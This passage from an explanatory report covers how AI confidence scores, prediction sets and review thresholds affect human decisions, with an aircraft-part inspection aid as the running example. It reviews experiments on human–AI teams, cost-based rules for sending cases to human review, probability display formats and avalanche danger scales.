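In another part of the match, an AI teammate could answer before anyone had checked what it would say, and a wrong answer could lose points for the whole team. Teams could mute an AI in advance, so they had to decide whether to trust it in general. Eight of the nine teams gained points by muting, but 73% of their decisions came later than the best moment, often after the AI had lost them points. Teams that muted too early tended to do so by a wide margin. An inspection department could make either mistake when it decides whether to let the aid clear parts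 by itself.

The consequences of a label also affect how readily people accept it. Loconte, Monaro and colleagues (2025), in *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*, asked 373 members of the public to judge whether written statements were true. Participants saw an invented AI's judgement on a scale from "lie" to "truth", where positions nearer the ends showed more confidence, and then marked their own on the same scale. The more confident the AI's judgement that a statement was a lie, the further participants' judgements were from the AI's.

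Some of this is arithmetic, because a person who ignored the AI and always chose the middle of the scale would also be further from its more confident judgements. But that would happen equally for truths and lies, and the distance grew significantly only for lies. People's changes made the more accurate AI's judgements worse, lowering the AUROC from 0.90 to 0.76. Loconte and colleagues suggest that people normally assume others are honest and are reluctant to accuse them. A technician might similarly resist a confident "damage" label that would ground an aircraft, though the experiment didn't test such a choice.

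### Trials of prediction sets

An operator can see a conformal prediction set, a list of possible answers that grows when the model is less certain, instead of one answer and a score. In *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024) ran a randomised trial that compared these sets with sets of a fixed size. Both kinds contained the right answer at the same guaranteed rate, but people were more accurate with the conformal sets. People can judge from the size of a conformal set how hard a case is, and in easy cases a short set can rule out most options.

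The benefit of prediction sets depends on what people would otherwise see. *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling* (Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2024) compared them with a display of the model's top answer or top few answers. On easy images, people did no better with prediction sets and sometimes did worse. The sets helped somewhat more than the other displays on images unlike the model's training data, especially when the sets were small.

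This fits how the sets work. The top answer is usually right on an easy image, so adding a second option lets people choose the wrong one. It is often wrong on a hard image, where a set may include the right answer for a person to recognise. The two-label inspection aid could gain little from sets, because its only set with more than one label is "damage or no damage". A version that named ten types of damage might gain more, if technicians could tell apart the types left in the set.

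### Why the results conflict

The table compares the accuracy of people and AI in three of the experiments. The last column covers people who saw the AI's answers with confidence scores or probabilities.

| Task | Participants | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visual puzzles | Students | 24.6% | 60% | 60.5% |
| Law school test | Students | Not tested | 60% | 47.0% |
| Quiz questions | Experienced players | 42.8% | 59.4% | 81.7% |

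Only the quiz teams clearly did better than the AI alone. They had knowledge that the AIs lacked, and the organisers had chosen questions on which people and AIs tended to have different strengths. The teams also had two AIs, written explanations and time to talk, so their success is not evidence for confidence scores in particular.

Feedback helps people learn what a score means, but it is not enough to improve their decisions. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy told their workers the right answer after every case and still found no gain in accuracy from the scores. In Li and Steyvers' experiment, accuracy rose sharply because participants only had to judge whether the AI was right, and its confidence was their only clue. Most real tasks fall between these two. A department can find out where its own task falls by checking whether technicians are more accurate than the aid when the aid's scores are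 low.

The biggest gap in the evidence is how experts use confidence figures. Of the experiments described here, only McGuirl and Sarter's tested trained operators on their own kind of work. It had 15 pilots in each group and used an aid that is now 20 years old. Inspection technicians, like those pilots, have knowledge that the aid lacks. But technicians may not learn about a missed crack until the next overhaul, whereas pilots quickly find out whether their response to icing has worked.

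The department could run its own trial on a few hundred parts whose condition inspectors have already established. Some technicians would see the aid's labels with scores, others would see only the labels, and both groups could examine parts by hand as usual. If the technicians with scores caught no more of the aid's errors in the same inspection time, the display would not be helping them, however well calibrated the scores were.

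## How to present confidence and set rules for acting on it

A department that shows its technicians a score also has to decide how high the score must be before they can act on it without checking. That depends on what checks and errors cost. Suppose a label has a probability p of being right, a review costs r and an error costs e. Accepting the label costs (1 − p) × e on average. Reviewing it costs r, assuming that the reviewer catches every error. Accepting is cheaper when:

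(1 − p) × e < r, which gives p > 1 − r/e

*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) calls this Chow's rule, after a paper from 1970.

Suppose a hand inspection costs 1 unit and a wrong label costs 15. The threshold is 1 − 1/15, or about 0.93. Before correction, the inspection aid gives 600 of its 1,000 labels a score of 0.95, so the department accepts them and expects 30 errors costing 450 units. But only 90% of these labels are right, so there are 60 errors costing 900 units. Inspecting all 600 parts would have cost 600 units.

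The other 400 labels score 0.70 and are right 60% of the time. This gap is twice as large, but it does not affect any decision, because 0.70 and 0.60 are both below the threshold and the parts go to an inspector either way. Chow's rule depends only on which side of the threshold the true probability lies. Engineers should therefore check calibration most carefully around 0.93. An average such as expected calibration error does not focus on that region.

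Once engineers correct the scores to 0.90 and 0.60, every label falls below the threshold, so at these costs the aid is not accurate enough to clear any part by itself.

### When costs differ

A missed crack usually costs more than a false alarm. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) gives a more general rule for such cases. The software chooses the label with the lowest expected cost, but sends the case to review if that cost is higher than the cost of a review. If a review costs 1, a false alarm 3 and a missed crack 15, the software needs a confidence of 0.93 (1 − 1/15) to clear a part but only 0.67 (1 − 1/3) to declare it damaged.

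The cost of review can also vary from case to case, as *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) allows. If inspecting a part deep inside an engine costs 5 units, the threshold for clearing it falls to 0.67. This makes sense only if a missed crack there costs no more than elsewhere. If a missed crack there costs 75 units, the threshold returns to 0.93.

Inspectors also miss some of the aid's errors. If they catch only a share s of them, the threshold becomes 1 − r/(s × e), which is 0.92 when s = 0.8 and 0.87 when s = 0.5. At s = 0.5, the department would do better to accept the 600 labels that are right 90% of the time than to pay to inspect them, though improving the inspections would be better still.

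When errors are very expensive, the confidence threshold is hard to validate. If a missed crack costs 1,000 times as much as an inspection, the threshold for skipping the inspection is 0.999. Supporting the claim that results with that score are right 99.9% of the time takes about 3,000 error-free cases with that score, which few departments will have.

### Error rate and coverage

A higher threshold means fewer errors among the accepted labels but leaves more parts for inspectors. The aid's coverage is the share of cases it handles without review. Suppose a better aid has well-calibrated scores and gives 400 labels a score of 0.99, 300 a score of 0.95, 200 a score of 0.85 and 100 a score of 0.60. The table uses the original costs of 1 and 15.

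| Labels accepted without review | Coverage | Errors accepted | Error rate among accepted labels | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0 | – | 1,000 |
| 0.99 only | 40% | 4 | 1.0% | 660 |
| 0.95 and above | 70% | 19 | 2.7% | 585 |
| 0.85 and above | 90% | 49 | 5.4% | 835 |
| All | 100% | 89 | 8.9% | 1,335 |

Accepting labels scored 0.95 and above costs the least, as the threshold of 0.93 implies. A department that had promised an error rate below 2% would have to limit coverage to 40%, which would cost 75 units more.

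The trade-off exists only because the scores separate labels that are likely correct from those that are likely wrong. If every label had the same score, the department could only accept them all for 1,335 units or inspect them all for 1,000.

### When inspectors run short of time

The cheapest rule in the table sends 300 parts a day to inspectors. If they have time for only 100, they should inspect the parts scored 0.60, leaving the department to accept the 200 labels scored 0.85. Accepting one of these labels costs 2.25 units on average (0.15 × 15), so each extra inspection would save 1.25 units after its own cost. The shortage therefore costs 250 units a day, which the department can consider when deciding whether to hire another inspector.

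Capacity has to be planned for each working day. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (2024) points out that balancing people's work over a month is different from balancing it daily. If parts have to leave on Monday, spare capacity on Thursday does not help with them.

If parts can wait, the cost of a review depends on the queue. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) keeps the same form of rule but replaces r with the full cost of adding one more case, including the delay it causes. Suppose each part costs 0.05 units for every inspection it waits for. Joining a queue of 20 costs 1 unit in waiting and 1 for the inspection, so the threshold falls to 0.87. With 100 parts in the queue, it falls to 0.60. This simple version leaves out the delay to parts that arrive later, which the paper's calculation includes.

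In a test on 50,000 medical exam questions, taking the queue into account made no difference when experts could answer each question before the next one arrived. When they were slower, doing so was essential for keeping costs down. But a falling threshold means the aid clears more doubtful parts on the busiest days. For safety-critical parts, the department should probably set a minimum threshold and let the aircraft wait.

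Reviews also provide the data needed to set the threshold, because nobody learns whether an accepted label was right. If the first few labels reviewed at some score happen to be correct, a system that relies on them may start accepting every label at that score, and the mistake would never be found. Saketos and colleagues therefore use a cautious estimate, the lowest accuracy reasonably consistent with the reviews so far. They tested this on language models, using agreement between repeated answers as the confidence score. Over a run of 30,000 cases with no queue, their formula would require about 184 reviews at one confidence level, with no errors found, before the system accepted answers at that level under the 0.93 threshold.

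Their method assumes that accuracy at each confidence level never changes and that experts are always right. Once the system accepts nearly all the answers at some level, there would be little warning if those answers became less accurate. *Learning to Defer in Congested Systems* (2024), which uses content moderation as its example, argues that setting aside staff time to label cases separately can waste capacity, because the number of posts fluctuates. The inspection department still needs to inspect some accepted parts at random, but it could inspect more of them on quiet days if it records how many parts each inspected part represents.

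### Percentages, frequencies and words

The same score can appear on a screen in many forms. The table shows how a corrected score of 0.90 for "no damage" might look.

| Format | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage | "90%" | Does not say what it is a percentage of |
| Natural frequency | "Right in 90 of 100 cases like this" | Takes more space and needs a clear definition of "like this" |
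| Band | "Medium (80–93%)" | Hides differences within the band |
| Word | "Very likely" | Means different things to different people |
| Range | "88–92%" | Readers may not know what the ends mean |
| Answer set | "Damage or no damage" | Says little when there are only two labels |
| No score, automatic referral | "Inspect by hand" | Hides how close the decision was |

Most of the evidence on how people read these formats comes from medicine, climate reports and intelligence work. According to *Beyond Fracture Probability*, people consistently understand natural frequencies more easily than percentages, partly because stating a frequency requires naming the group it refers to. Pictures of 100 figures with some highlighted help further, even for people who are poor with numbers.

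Individual experiments show a smaller advantage for frequencies over words. *Regulatory Interventions for Package Inserts and Patient Medication Information*, a review, describes a study of 187 people in which frequencies led to better estimates than words for two of four side effects. Frequencies still suit the aid because engineers already have the counts from their calibration check. "Of 600 labels with this score, 540 were right" is also harder to mistake for a statement about this particular part.

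Words convey probabilities much less accurately than numbers. The same review reports that 120 patients taking statins put the chance of a "common" side effect at 34.2% on average, but at 8.1% when they saw the equivalent numbers. For "rare", the figures were 18.0% and 2.1%.

Some organisations try to solve this by giving each word a fixed meaning, but their scales differ. "Likely" means 55–80% in the standard for US intelligence reports. In the scales compared in *Dimensions of uncertainty communication*, it means 60–90% for NATO, 66–90% for the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) and 66–100% for the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). A score of 0.85 would be "likely" on these three scales but "very likely" on the US scale.

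A published scale does little good if people don't look at it. Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal probabilities*, gave 924 members of the public eight statements from US intelligence reports and asked what range of probabilities the writers meant. They then measured how much each answer overlapped with the official range. An answer of 1–15% for "very unlikely", officially 5–20%, scores 53%, because the two ranges overlap on 10 of the 19 percentage points they cover together.

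| How readers could see the official range | Average overlap |
|---|---|
| Not at all | 32% |
| By opening a table | 39% |
| By holding the mouse over the word | 40% |
| In brackets beside the word | 66% |

Only about half the people who could open the table or use the mouse did so even once, although the instructions told them they could. Putting the numbers in brackets worked much better. One reason to keep the words as well is that staff may resist bare numbers. Wintle and colleagues describe a Canadian intelligence unit that put figures such as "1/10" beside its words for eight years. Analysts objected at first that numbers, particularly percentages, would look like scientific measurements, but they got used to them.

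Context also changes what a word means, in ways that are hard to predict. *Communicating the uncertainty in estimated greenhouse gas emissions from agriculture* cites evidence that people read the same word as a higher probability when the outcome is severe. Other research suggests that people take "likely" to mean a lower probability when a severe outcome is also rare. A missed crack is both severe and rare, so the department can't assume that its technicians will read "unlikely to be cracked" as the developer intended.

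### Bands, ranges and automatic referral

Confidence bands are useful if their boundaries fall where the decision changes. The IPCC's "very likely" band covers 90–100%, so it would group a score of 0.90, which calls for an inspection, with a score of 0.95, which does not. If the department wants bands, it should set a boundary at 0.93 and name each band after the action it requires.

A range can show how much evidence lies behind a score. If 540 of 600 past labels were right, the true rate is probably between 88% and 92%, all below the 0.93 threshold. If only 60 labels had been checked and 54 were right, the range would be about 80% to 95%, so the true rate could be above or below the threshold. The range matters more to the engineer who sets the rule than to the technician who follows it.

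A probability range should show both ends. The IPCC defines "likely" as more than 66% and "very likely" as more than 90%, and Wintle and colleagues note that readers may wonder whether "likely" stops at 90%. They cite an earlier experiment in which writing out "66–100%" made readers less inclined to pull their estimates towards the middle.

The department could also hide the score and let the software apply the threshold, so that the technician sees only "no damage" or "inspect by hand". Technicians then couldn't misread the score, and the software could adjust the threshold to the queue, which would be hard for a person to do mentally. The evidence for this approach is indirect. Cohen and colleagues' rule for choosing between a student's answer and the AI's did better than students who saw the probabilities, but the researchers worked out the rule afterwards. Hiding the score also withholds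 information from technicians who know something the aid does not. For example, a technician who remembers that a part was repaired last month might want to know that it passed with 0.94 rather than 0.999.

A reasonable compromise is to show the technician the required action first, with the confidence score beside it, and to let the technician order an inspection but not cancel one.

### What to show with a score

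A score on its own leaves out much of what the technician needs to interpret it. A fuller display might read:

> No damage is visible in this photograph. Inspect by hand.
> Of 600 labels with this score, 540 were right.
> Model 4.2's scores were last checked against inspections on November 20, 2026.
> The photograph is within the tested conditions.
> 9 of 10 summaries recommended the same action.

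The first line shows which claim the score refers to. "No damage visible in this photograph" is a weaker claim than "no damage anywhere on this part", and weaker still than "safe to return to service". The technician could easily read a score for the first claim as a score for the last.

The model version and date show whether the count still applies. If the supplier installed version 4.3 yesterday, the display should indicate that nobody has checked that version's scores. An old date is also a warning that the count may no longer apply.

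If a photograph falls outside the operational design domain, the safest display is a warning with no score, because a technician who sees a small warning beside a large "99%" may read only the number. *Climate scientists set the bar of proof too high* describes a similar practice at the IPCC, whose reports rate the evidence for a finding separately from the finding's likelihood and generally give a likelihood only when confidence in the evidence is high.

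The last line is about the language model's summary and should stay separate from the score. It is mainly a warning. If four of the ten summaries recommend something else, the technician should not rely on the one on the screen.

### Timing and level of detail

Five lines may be too many for someone in a hurry. EASA advises developers on this in the concept paper that contains its monitoring objectives. The advice covers explanations of AI output in general, and the intended users include maintenance engineers.

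EASA wants information to appear before an action that affects the operation. For example, the crew should know before a system lowers the aircraft's landing gear, because this changes how the aircraft performs and could startle them. When time is critical, an explanation may not help in the moment and can come afterwards. Training also counts as advance explanation, since people who have learned how a system works can interpret much of its behavior themselves.

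The technician has to see the label, the required action and any warning before signing off the part. The reasons behind the threshold belong in training.

The amount of detail should depend on the task, the user's expertise, the time available and the user's trust in the system. A novice may need the reasoning explained in full, while an experienced user under pressure needs a short explanation. EASA also wants users to be able to ask for more detail and, where the system allows it, set how much they see by default.

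Wintle and colleagues' results suggest that many people will never open details that are available on request, so anything that could change the decision has to be visible from the start. EASA is probably right that people who trust a system may accept less detail, but a technician who trusts the aid too much has the greatest need to see that its scores are out of date. The department could therefore let technicians hide the counts but not the warnings.

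### Avalanche forecasts, from forecaster to skier

Europe's avalanche warning services have long communicated uncertain judgements to people who may act on them within hours. Human forecasters make the judgements, but the steps from evidence to displayed level to decision are much like those in the inspection department. *End user and forecaster interpretations of the European Avalanche Danger Scale* (Ebert, Miller and colleagues, 2025) examines how well the system works in Scotland.

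An avalanche forecaster judges how stable the snow is, how widespread the weakest spots are and how large an avalanche could be. A standard table, the EAWS Matrix, combines the three judgements into one of five danger levels, from "low" to "very high". The public sees a coloured level with a short description, which may say that triggering an avalanche is "possible" or "likely". Forecasts also give details such as the altitudes and slope directions most affected. A skier then has to decide whether to cross a particular slope.

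An avalanche danger level covers a region of at least 50 to 100 square kilometres, so it does not give the chance of an avalanche on a particular slope. That chance also depends on what the skier does. Forecasters have generally avoided numbers for these reasons, and because calling a 10% chance of an avalanche "unlikely" could be irresponsible.

Most users consider more than the danger level. Of 658 who described their habits, 598 also used the information on altitude and slope direction, and 401 of these also used the type of avalanche expected. The respondents were mostly experienced and had volunteered for the survey, so they may be more diligent than average.

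Ebert and colleagues asked 320 users and 19 of Scotland's 24 professional forecasters to estimate the chance that a person crossing a large steep slope would trigger an avalanche at each level. The table shows the median answers.

| Danger level | Users | Forecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 5% | 2% |
| Moderate | 22% | 17% |
| Considerable | 50% | 50% |
| High | 70% | 74% |
| Very high | 90% | 90% |

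Both groups' estimates were far too high. According to one estimate that Ebert and colleagues cite, the chance is no more than about 1% at "considerable" and 10% at "high". Both groups also underestimated the difference between levels. Studies suggest that the risk at least doubles with each level and may rise tenfold, but the users' median estimate rose by only 40% from "considerable" to "high". A skier may therefore not change plans enough when the forecast rises by one level. The survey accepted only whole numbers from 0 to 100, which made very small chances hard to express, but few people gave answers near the bottom of the scale.

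Even the professionals disagreed about what the words meant. When asked how many slopes in 100 would avalanche if triggering was "likely", the forecasters gave answers from 8 to 64, and 10 of the 19 said 50 or fewer. Their average was close to the users' average, so comparing only the averages would have hidden this disagreement. Users gave lower figures when asked for a number of slopes out of 100 than when asked for a percentage.

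The inspection aid's scores could mislead technicians in much the same way. The chance of an error falls tenfold between scores of 0.90 and 0.99, and again between 0.99 and 0.999, though the scores look close together. Showing them as "wrong 1 time in 10", "1 in 100" and "1 in 1,000" would make the differences easier to see. Before choosing a display, the department could follow Ebert and colleagues' method and ask its engineers and technicians separately to write down what each version means to them. It should compare individual answers as well as averages, since a single technician who reads "likely" as 8% could clear a cracked part.
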